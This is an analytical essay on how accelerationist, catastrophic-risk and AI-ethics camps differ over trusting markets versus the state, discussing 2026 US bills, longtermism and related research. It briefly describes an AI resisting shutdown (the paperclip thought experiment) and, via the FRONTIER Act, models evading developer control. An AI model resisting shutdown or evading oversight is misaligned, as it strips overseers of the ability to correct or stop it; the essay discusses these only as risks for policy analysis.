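Anyone deciding whether to restrict advanced AI to a few supervised organizations has to decide how far to trust companies and governments. This trust is a deep core belief, but whether someone is on the left or right is a poor predictor of their views on AI policy. In 2026 an American administration with close ties to accelerationists was clearing new models before their release, while some people who wanted strict rules for AI distrusted regulators in most other fields.

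### Why accelerationists trust markets

The accelerationist case relies heavily on the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Hayek argued that a central planner could not run an economy well from statistics alone, because much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as a ship about to sail half empty. Only a few people know each fact of this kind, and it may be out of date by next week.

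Hayek argued that economies adjust to change because prices pass on the effects of local knowledge. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. A planner would have to hear about the change and then compare every use of tin, by which time the facts would have changed again. He concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions.

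Andreessen cites this "knowledge problem" in his manifesto, and it applies to AI. A regulator who had to approve each use of a language model would need to know what millions of people might do with it, which even its developer doesn't know.

The argument is much weaker against safety tests. A buyer can judge whether a model writes good code, but usually can't tell whether it would evade its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. A handful of companies hold most of that knowledge, and subscription prices don't reveal it, though users do find some faults that developers miss. Hayek himself accepted bans on poisonous substances in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He also wrote that prices cannot deal with factory smoke, because it harms people who have no part in the sale.

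Accelerationists also complain that regulation protects established companies. A $5 million audit costs 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half the money of a start-up that has raised $10 million. The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 why such rules still attract sincere support. His example was the American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please the bootleggers while repeating the Baptists' arguments.

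Andreessen applied "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and his bootleggers are executives who would earn more if the law kept out start-ups and open models. He expects the bootleggers to win. He argues that reformers wanted to end "too big to fail" banks after the 2008 financial crisis, but the biggest banks grew bigger under the law that followed.

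Yandle's theory gives people a good reason to check who profits from a rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule is justified, since the Baptists might have been right about alcohol. The complaint about start-ups is also weaker when a rule exempts them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would vary its requirements with the size of the developer. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin defended it as covering only a handful of companies. Such a law would not stop a start-up from forming, though it might discourage one from growing past the threshold.

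The companies' behaviour is harder to interpret. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly called for licensing powerful models in 2023, which Andreessen's account would predict. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and blamed Anthropic's business interests. So critics have accused one company of self-interest for wanting strict rules and another for wanting lax ones. Both accusations may be true, but the rules a company asks for can't confirm its motive on their own, because self-interest could explain either request.

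### Why the catastrophic-risk camp turns to the state

Factory smoke is the standard example of an external cost, one that falls on people outside a transaction. The catastrophic-risk camp regards human extinction as the extreme case. Suppose that a company expects to make $10 billion from a model that has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everybody. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh up safety rules. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the expected cost is

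8 billion × $10 million ÷ 10,000 = $8 trillion.

The company can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $100 million, so the release looks very profitable. Courts normally correct this by making companies pay for the harm they do, but they can't collect more than a company owns, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. The company's executives would die too, which should make them more cautious. But each executive's own life is only one of the eight billion at stake, and they may believe the risk is much smaller than outsiders think.

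Accelerationists can answer that the benefits are external too. If Nordhaus is right that innovators capture about 2 per cent of the value they create, a profit of $10 billion implies $500 billion of value for society as a whole. The release would then be worth the risk if the chance of extinction were below about one in 160,000. The numbers are only illustrative, but someone who thinks the danger is remote enough can accept the whole argument about external costs and still oppose the regulation.

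The camp's other argument is that laboratories in a race may not slow down voluntarily. Suppose two laboratories create a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if both race, 9 per cent if one slows down and 2 per cent if both do. A laboratory that slows down alone loses its position in the market and reduces the risk by only one percentage point. Each might prefer that both slow down but still refuse to go first. A law could solve this problem by binding them both.

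Many people inside the industry say they are in roughly this position. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it as asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. The signatories mentioned "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

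A leading company can evidently resist that pressure for some weeks. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the start of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The camp's stricter members want far longer pauses.

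A national law would also not slow the race between countries, and accelerationists warn that American restraint would hand the lead to China. The employees concede part of this point by asking for an international effort. If other governments refused to join, a domestic law would reduce the pressure American companies put on each other, but not the pressure from foreign competitors.

### Why the AI ethics camp distrusts both

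The AI ethics camp distrusts the largest technology companies because they own most of the chips, data and cloud computing that advanced AI needs. The people AI systems assess, such as job applicants and tenants, have also rarely chosen to deal with those companies. In many fields, people with this complaint look to the state for protection, but the state often buys AI systems itself.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to an image of the thief. In 2018 Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, helped organise staff against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Military use has since become a more pressing worry. In March 2026 the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) republished a news report that the American armed forces had used Anthropic's tools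 in the war on Iran, and that members of both parties had criticised the administration's treatment of the company.

Laws that target catastrophe can leave out this kind of harm. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) counts two things a model might do as catastrophic risks: carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control. But it excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A member of the ethics camp could reasonably object that some of the most dangerous users of AI are government agencies acting within the law.

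The camp therefore tends to favour rules about what anybody may do with AI. San Francisco, for example, banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. The difficulty is that the government that has to enforce rules against companies also runs the police and the army. Courts and narrowly written laws leave officials less discretion, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

### People the left-right line misplaces

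Many accelerationists want more from the state than Hayek's argument justifies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Sacks helped to write, offered federal land for data centres and promised faster permits. It also called for stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips, although much of the Tech Right prefers to sell them. Its supporters want the government to interfere less with American developers while obstructing Chinese ones. That position is coherent for somebody who cares most about national power, but Hayek's argument that planners lack the necessary information applies to chips as much as to tin.

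By the summer of 2026, the same administration was deciding in practice when companies could release their best models. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, OpenAI had planned an open launch but began with a preview for a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman announced this as "bad news". In July the administration gave OpenAI permission to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. The formal review process was voluntary, but by waiting for permission OpenAI treated it much like a licensing requirement.

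Some of the loudest complaints about this came from Democrats. Five senators wrote a letter objecting to unpredictable oversight and unclear standards for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A libertarian might have raised many of the same objections.

In the catastrophic-risk camp, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, makes an exception for AI. He founded an organisation that campaigns against the Jones Act, a law protecting American shipping from foreign competition, but he supported California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed it. SB 1047 was not a licensing law, but a libertarian can support licences as the same kind of exception.

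### Would safety rules concentrate power?

People in every camp worry that safety rules could concentrate power. To halt the training of a model, a government must be able to find out who is training one, and later officials could use that ability against their rivals. If the rules reduce the number of developers, the remaining companies gain influence over everyone who depends on them. If only those companies and the government can use the most capable systems, both gain an advantage over the public.

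The camps emphasise different parts of this danger. Andreessen worries about a government-protected cartel, the ethics camp about unaccountable corporations, and Buterin about a small political elite. AI companies have adopted similar language. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* opposes concentrating power among "a few companies, governments, or individuals". Altman, who heads one of the few companies in question, repeated the warning in an August interview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

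The objection is a good reason to limit a regulator's powers and let courts review its decisions. It is a weaker reason to have no regulator, because an unregulated market has not spread frontier AI widely either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If one of them pulled far ahead of the others, its owners might gain more power than any of the current bills would give an official. Whether someone fears that outcome more than an overly powerful regulator depends partly on how quickly they expect competitors to catch up, and partly on a much older judgement about private and public power.

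### Five choices from late 2026

Three bills before Congress, a proposal from OpenAI and a lawsuit offered very different ways of dividing responsibility between companies and the state.

| Proposal | Who would decide what is safe enough? | Which camp could accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Mostly developers, with private verifiers and a government power to block | Catastrophic-risk as a first step, and some accelerationists |
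| MONITOR Act | The government, before each release, with private verifiers | Catastrophic-risk, and AI ethics with reservations |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government, with its own evaluators inside companies | Catastrophic-risk, and much of AI ethics |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Laboratories, by agreement | Part of catastrophic-risk |
| Antitrust suit | Each company separately, or the government by law | Accelerationist, and AI ethics in part |

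*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills as they stood in early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act gives markets the largest role. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to verify what developers do. Its supporters hope that verifiers competing for business will keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can, which is close to Hayek's view of competition. But if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, the verifiers have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008.

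The July version appealed to people with quite different outlooks. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the technology-friendly right, called it unusually promising, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, welcomed how quickly Congress had produced it. That version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The revised bill drops that feature, which accelerationists wanted most, and its original Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined it. The ethics camp could support the bill's transparency rules but would find little about discrimination or surveillance.

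Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act treats an advanced model more like a new medicine, which a company may not sell until the government approves it. Schiff's main evidence against self-regulation is the past decade of social media, so the underlying belief is about technology companies in general (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The catastrophic-risk camp could readily accept the bill. The ethics camp shares Schiff's view of the companies but has reason to worry about letting a president decide which models reach the public. Accelerationists would oppose the bill in principle, although Hashim and colleagues note that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

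The draft SAFE AI Act gives the state the largest role. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before the companies used them internally. The draft also addresses both of the catastrophic-risk camp's economic arguments. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so they would bear some of the external cost. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, could limit how fast capabilities grow, which would restrain all American competitors at once. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time by the camp's own forecasts.

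Its sponsors don't all defend it the same way. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Democrat Sara Jacobs says, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Because this claim covers every industry, it is a plain statement of a deep core belief. The Republican Celeste Maloy talks instead about clear rules, outside checks and room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

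Much of the ethics camp could accept the draft's liability rules and its respect for state laws. A September letter to Senate leaders suggests that support for government standards has become broad. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed it with the Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. Accelerationists who object to approval before release would find the draft even worse than the MONITOR Act.

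In June, the Institute for Security and Technology commented on an earlier framework, warning that a requirement to pass government tests is only as strong as the agency's capacity to carry them out. It also suggested that, with so few laboratories to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Both points are relevant to the choice between the bills but don't depend on a deep core belief.

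On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed starting with an agreement among AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want the companies to limit superintelligence and require safeguards before each step up. The limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman suggest basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also praise competition because it "helps prevent a concentration of power". They want companies to compete, but only up to the limits the companies have agreed among themselves.

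Members of the catastrophic-risk camp who see a cautious laboratory as the best hope could welcome this proposal. Others would point out that each company has the same reason to break a voluntary agreement as it has for not slowing down alone. The ethics camp has little cause to trust limits that companies choose for themselves, and accelerationists object to the ceiling. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a limit that rises only after a developer has demonstrated safeguards could be a real restraint, but someone other than the developer would have to judge the demonstration.

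An agreement of this kind may also be illegal. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down after Amodei published an essay calling for cooperation and leaders of the other three publicly supported it the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs say that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They would have to prove that an essay and some public replies amount to an agreement, which is doubtful.

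The plaintiffs object to rivals restraining one another by private agreement. They accept that a company may slow down on its own or ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American courts have been unsympathetic to safety as an excuse for agreements between rivals. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

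Andreessen, who lists cartels among his enemies, should like this view of the market. The ethics camp could share the suspicion that giant companies are colluding, but probably not the complaint that customers are getting less AI for their money. The suit is a serious obstacle for the catastrophic-risk camp because it challenges the most direct way for companies to escape a race. Yet the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. Amodei had already asked the government to "at least enable" safety talks between laboratories, which would again let the state decide when rivals may cooperate.

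## Do they disagree about whose welfare counts?

Amodei's six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model set back anyone the model would have helped, and it may have protected people the model would have harmed. How someone weighs the two depends partly on whom they count. Sabatier and Weible class the priority of different groups' welfare as a deep core belief, so a disagreement about whom to count would belong in that tier. It is only partly right to say, as many do, that the catastrophic-risk camp cares about trillions of people who may never exist while the AI ethics camp cares about people whom AI is hurting now. Anyone who thinks AI might kill everybody alive has reason enough to worry without counting future people.

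### Weak and strong longtermism

Weak longtermism is the view that people should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the strong form in *The case for strong longtermism* and define the far future as everything from about a hundred years onwards. They separate a claim about value from a claim about duty, since somebody might agree that an option would do the most good and still deny that anyone has to choose it.

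The claim about value concerns the most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money. They argue that in those decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. Their benchmark for near-term good is bed nets against malaria, which save a life for around $4,000, so $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives.

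Whether $100 can do better by improving the far future depends on how many people will live in it. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate is that 100 trillion people are still to come, if humanity stays on Earth for another million years with ten billion lives per century. Their main estimate, which allows for space settlement and conscious digital minds, is a trillion trillion. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. Each $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives on the restricted estimate, or a trillion lives on the main one.

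The argument depends more on its AI figures than it first appears to. On the restricted estimate, new spending on asteroids or pandemics does less good per $100 than bed nets. Only spending on AI safety does clearly more good than bed nets, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports their numbers for it. A reader who doubts both those numbers and the prospect of space settlement could therefore share all their values and still reject their conclusion.

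### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a related argument long before in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with an apparent case for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. A utilitarian, who wants as much total welfare as possible, would seem to have no better cause than faster technology.

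Bostrom then reverses the conclusion, because delay loses a small part of the future whereas extinction loses all of it. If a spacefaring civilisation could last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least ten million years, or 1 per cent of that time. Realistic delays last years or decades. He concludes that utilitarians should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed. The founders of e/acc also want civilisation to capture as much of the universe's energy as it can, but in effect they accept only the first half of this argument, that delay is a loss.

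### When do future people change the answer?

About eight billion people are alive today. The table shows the expected number of lives a policy saves, which is the reduction in risk multiplied by the number of people at stake. The last column uses the restricted estimate of the number of future people.

| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Living people saved | Future people saved |
|---|---|---|
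| One percentage point | 80 million | 1 trillion |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 100 million |

American agencies value a life at $10 million, which makes saving 8,000 people worth $80 billion. A $10 billion programme that reduced the risk by one in a million would therefore be worth funding for the sake of living people alone, but a $10 trillion programme with the same effect would not. If the 100 million future people also count, the $10 trillion programme would be worth far more than it costs.

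Longtermism therefore affects whether a policy is worthwhile when the policy costs a great deal and reduces the risk very little. It is irrelevant to cheap precautions, and it adds little to the case for spending money on a policy that cuts the risk by a whole percentage point, because 80 million lives at $10 million each come to $800 trillion, more than six years of the world's economic output. Someone who puts the danger from AI at 10 per cent will usually be thinking about reductions of that size.

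### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley count only American lives and apply the methods that American agencies already use for road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next century, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of a 10 per cent risk from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from nuclear war. On these figures, an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

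They propose a package of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They assume that it would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. At least five people in nine would die in one, so each American's risk falls by about 0.055 percentage points:

330 million × 0.00055 = 181,500 lives saved.

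At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose the whole benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. Under the assumptions they find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The least certain number is the 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand versions of our world and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That seems plausible, but it is only a judgement. At most $10 billion of the package is for AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest is for dealing with pandemics. The calculation therefore supports paying for research. It doesn't show that a government should slow AI development, because the main drawback of doing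 so would be delayed benefits.

They leave future generations out because they think the longtermist argument "overshoots". If the absence of future people would be an overwhelming loss, a government should raise taxes sharply and cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk. No democracy would keep such a policy for long. They propose that longtermists argue publicly for projects that do little for anyone alive, such as sealed refuges whose residents could rebuild civilisation, and that governments fund these projects only as far as citizens are willing to pay.

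Häggström gives similar advice to safety advocates. He still accepts the longtermist argument but has lost enthusiasm for using it in public, because it is a roundabout way to warn people that they and their families could die within years. It may even lead them to think the danger is distant.

### Accelerationists count lives too

Accelerationists also appeal to future generations. In his manifesto, Andreessen looks forward to a population of 50 billion or more and, Prospect reports, accuses those who would slow technology of wanting "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death". But their stronger argument is about people already alive.

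The best statement of it comes from the philosopher who had put safety first. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only existing people, of whom about 170,000 die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose the average person has 40 years left. Suppose also that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, the launch raises life expectancy when

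(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on how far AI extends life, and falls to about 33 per cent if the average gain is only 20 years. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the technology safer. For most combinations of initial risk and safety progress, he finds that the best delay is a few years at most, although it is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

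At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, then a delay that removes one percentage point of extinction risk, and so saves 80 million living people, stops being worthwhile after about 15 months. In Bostrom's earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the same reduction justified a delay of ten million years, though he also wrote then that anyone who cares only about existing people should give more weight to speed.

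Longtermists have the strongest reason to wait, while concern for living people favours haste if AI will cure ageing, so the common account is partly backwards. Putting living people first isn't enough to justify caution, but the ethics camp can still argue for it because many of its members doubt that AI will cure ageing, and because the people who would receive a cure first may not be those who bear the harm.

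*Full speed ahead!* by Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation omits future generations, whom many living people care about. Bostrom says in his own paper that he has adopted one perspective and left the other for future work, which limits what a policymaker should take from it. Häggström also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, but offers no survey of what people would accept. Häggström's stronger point is that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble, just as a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are.

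### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, think the catastrophic-risk and accelerationist camps have a common origin. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits), extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Truthdig, Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while.

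In their 2024 paper "The TESCREAL Bundle", Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build human-level AI come from Anglo-American eugenics, the twentieth-century movement that tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon after became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build such AI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps developers evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, so that it is possible to work out how to make each one safe.

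The historical link is real, but a belief's origins don't determine whether it is right. Eugenicists also supported the early campaign for birth control, and few people reject contraception for that reason. The history matters if the old ranking of people still affects decisions. Critics often cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, which suggested that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries are more productive and innovate more. Beckstead was comparing the effects of saving lives, not the worth of the lives themselves. Under his argument, people in poor countries could still get lower priority, which shows how concern for the far future can favour people who are already well off.

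In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the term helps outsiders notice beliefs that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. But Brennan argues that shared beliefs don't make them one group. Republicans and Democrats would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech, yet they are not one party. Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

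Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton misleadingly. Hinton had called AI that surpasses humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Gebru and Torres left out the end of his sentence, where he said that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed to be confronted urgently. The missing words show that one person can hold both concerns.

The other main charge is that longtermists discount living people for the sake of a speculative future. Torres argues that, for a longtermist, the worst thing about an AI apocalypse would be the trillions of people never born, and the eight billion deaths would be a lesser tragedy. Torres also asks what longtermists would refuse to do if the goal were paradise. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly criticizes wealthy parties in the global North, who worry about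 "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" elsewhere.

Brennan replies that most people already make sacrifices for the unborn, since most victims of climate change do not exist yet. Large effective altruist funders also divide their money between present and future people. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because people who expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, while others will worry more about the climate.

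That fairly describes most people in the catastrophic-risk camp, but it doesn't defend the strong theory. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four", and Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, concede that a government following the argument would impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today. Anyone who wants to avoid that result needs a moral limit on what one group may do to another for the greater good.

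Mogensen argues in *Staking Our Future* that high stakes alone don't make such limits insignificant. Mogensen also argues from the fact that large choices about the future change who is born. If the present generation chooses a worse future, the people living in it can't complain that another choice would have been better for them, because then they would not have existed. A longtermist can therefore believe that the far future matters most and still deny that governments may sacrifice living people to it.

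### Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harm?

Many in the ethics camp make the more practical complaint that warnings about extinction crowd out work on present harms. A *Nature* editorial took this view in June 2023, after that spring's open letters on pausing AI development and on extinction. Häggström expected each camp to accuse the other of stealing attention, but found that the accusations came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Frustrated safety advocates mostly objected to demands that they stop talking.

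Whether the accusation is true is an empirical question. One camp's gain is the other's loss if people have a fixed amount of attention for AI's effects on society, but both camps may gain if warnings about extinction make more people interested in those effects generally. Häggström cites a study by Erich Grunewald, who found that attention and resources for AI ethics appeared to grow substantially in the months after the open letters. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also just appeared, and could have raised interest in every question about AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly responds to critics who blame talk of extinction for hype and investment by arguing that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear.

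An experiment can separate these causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious these would be.

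As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than existential harms regardless of which headlines they had read. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points.

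One exception came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Together, the results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers care less about bias or misinformation.

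Survey results are much weaker evidence about institutions. A survey participant can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention remain open questions. The FRONTIER Act, for example, deals with catastrophic risk and contains little about discrimination. To show that the Act is a distraction, a critic would need evidence that Congress would otherwise have worked on discrimination. Researchers could look for this kind of displacement by tracking committee hearings, grants and regulators' staff over time.

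### Can an adult acquire a deep core belief?

Longtermism fits badly with the idea that people form their deep core beliefs in childhood. Philosophers coined the word only in about 2017, so the movement's leaders cannot have grown up with it. Torres has also changed sides more than once as an adult, on a question that should belong to the most stable tier of belief. In an interview with Sirius (*TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*), Torres recalls being very critical of transhumanism on first encountering it in the mid-2000s. Torres later became a longtermist and then broke with the movement.

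A defender of Sabatier could reply that the deep core belief is an older, simpler one, such as the conviction that a person's welfare matters equally wherever and whenever they live. Many people learn a version of that from their parents or their religion. Longtermism would then be a conclusion some of them reach after reading estimates of how many people will live in the future. This reply works well for strong longtermism, which depends partly on facts. Greaves and MacAskill say they are not sure it would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its output on the best long-term projects, and a change in spending could hardly overturn a basic conviction about whose welfare counts.

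The reply could protect the theory from any evidence, since a researcher can always say that an adult who changed their mind kept a deeper belief. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to identify the supposed deeper belief in advance and question the same people again years later. They couldn't identify it from policy positions alone. For example, according to Brennan, Torres now supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

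## Do they disagree about who counts as an expert?

Shulman and Thornley's case for public spending on precautions relies on Toby Ord's 10 per cent estimate of the risk from AI, which nobody can check for a century. A government that acts on this estimate must believe that a careful philosopher can judge the risk at least as well as the engineers who build AI or the people who live with its mistakes. Sabatier and Weible treat who should take part in government decisions as a deep core question. The camps tend to answer it differently, partly because they disagree about what counts as knowledge about AI.

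### Forecasts, thought experiments and tests

The catastrophic-risk camp fears an event that has never happened, so it has no past cases to start from and often uses thought experiments instead. In the best known, a very capable machine's only goal is to make paper clips. It would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it can't make paper clips when it is off, and the same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

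A story like this describes how a disaster could happen, but not how likely it is. To judge the likelihood, the camp relies on forecasts, in which people put a probability on an outcome, and on technical tests, in which researchers check whether a real model will do something dangerous. A high forecast is a reason to prioritize the danger, and tests show which models need attention. Someone who accepts both kinds of evidence can conclude that a developer should have to stop when a model reaches a certain test result, before it has hurt anybody.

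Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined how the people who produce this evidence became a community, studying its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They conclude that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might join a reading group, choose a job at an AI company because of what members say about doing good, and then read the safety papers they post. Members now work across industry, universities and policy organisations, which gives their methods influence far outside the community.

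*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and uses it to warn that relying heavily on trust and reputation could leave everyone thinking alike. But Ahmed and colleagues looked closely only at this community, so they can't show that it is more closed than academic AI ethics or venture capital.

Ethics and safety researchers differ more visibly in where they publish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. They found 1,770 ethics papers in the proceedings of two peer-reviewed conferences. AI safety had no such conference of its own, so they gathered most of the 1,780 safety papers from laboratories and individual researchers. They left out blog posts, although safety researchers discuss much of their newest work there. The ethics papers dealt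 mainly with injustice and tangible harm, and the safety papers with anticipating what more capable systems might do. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

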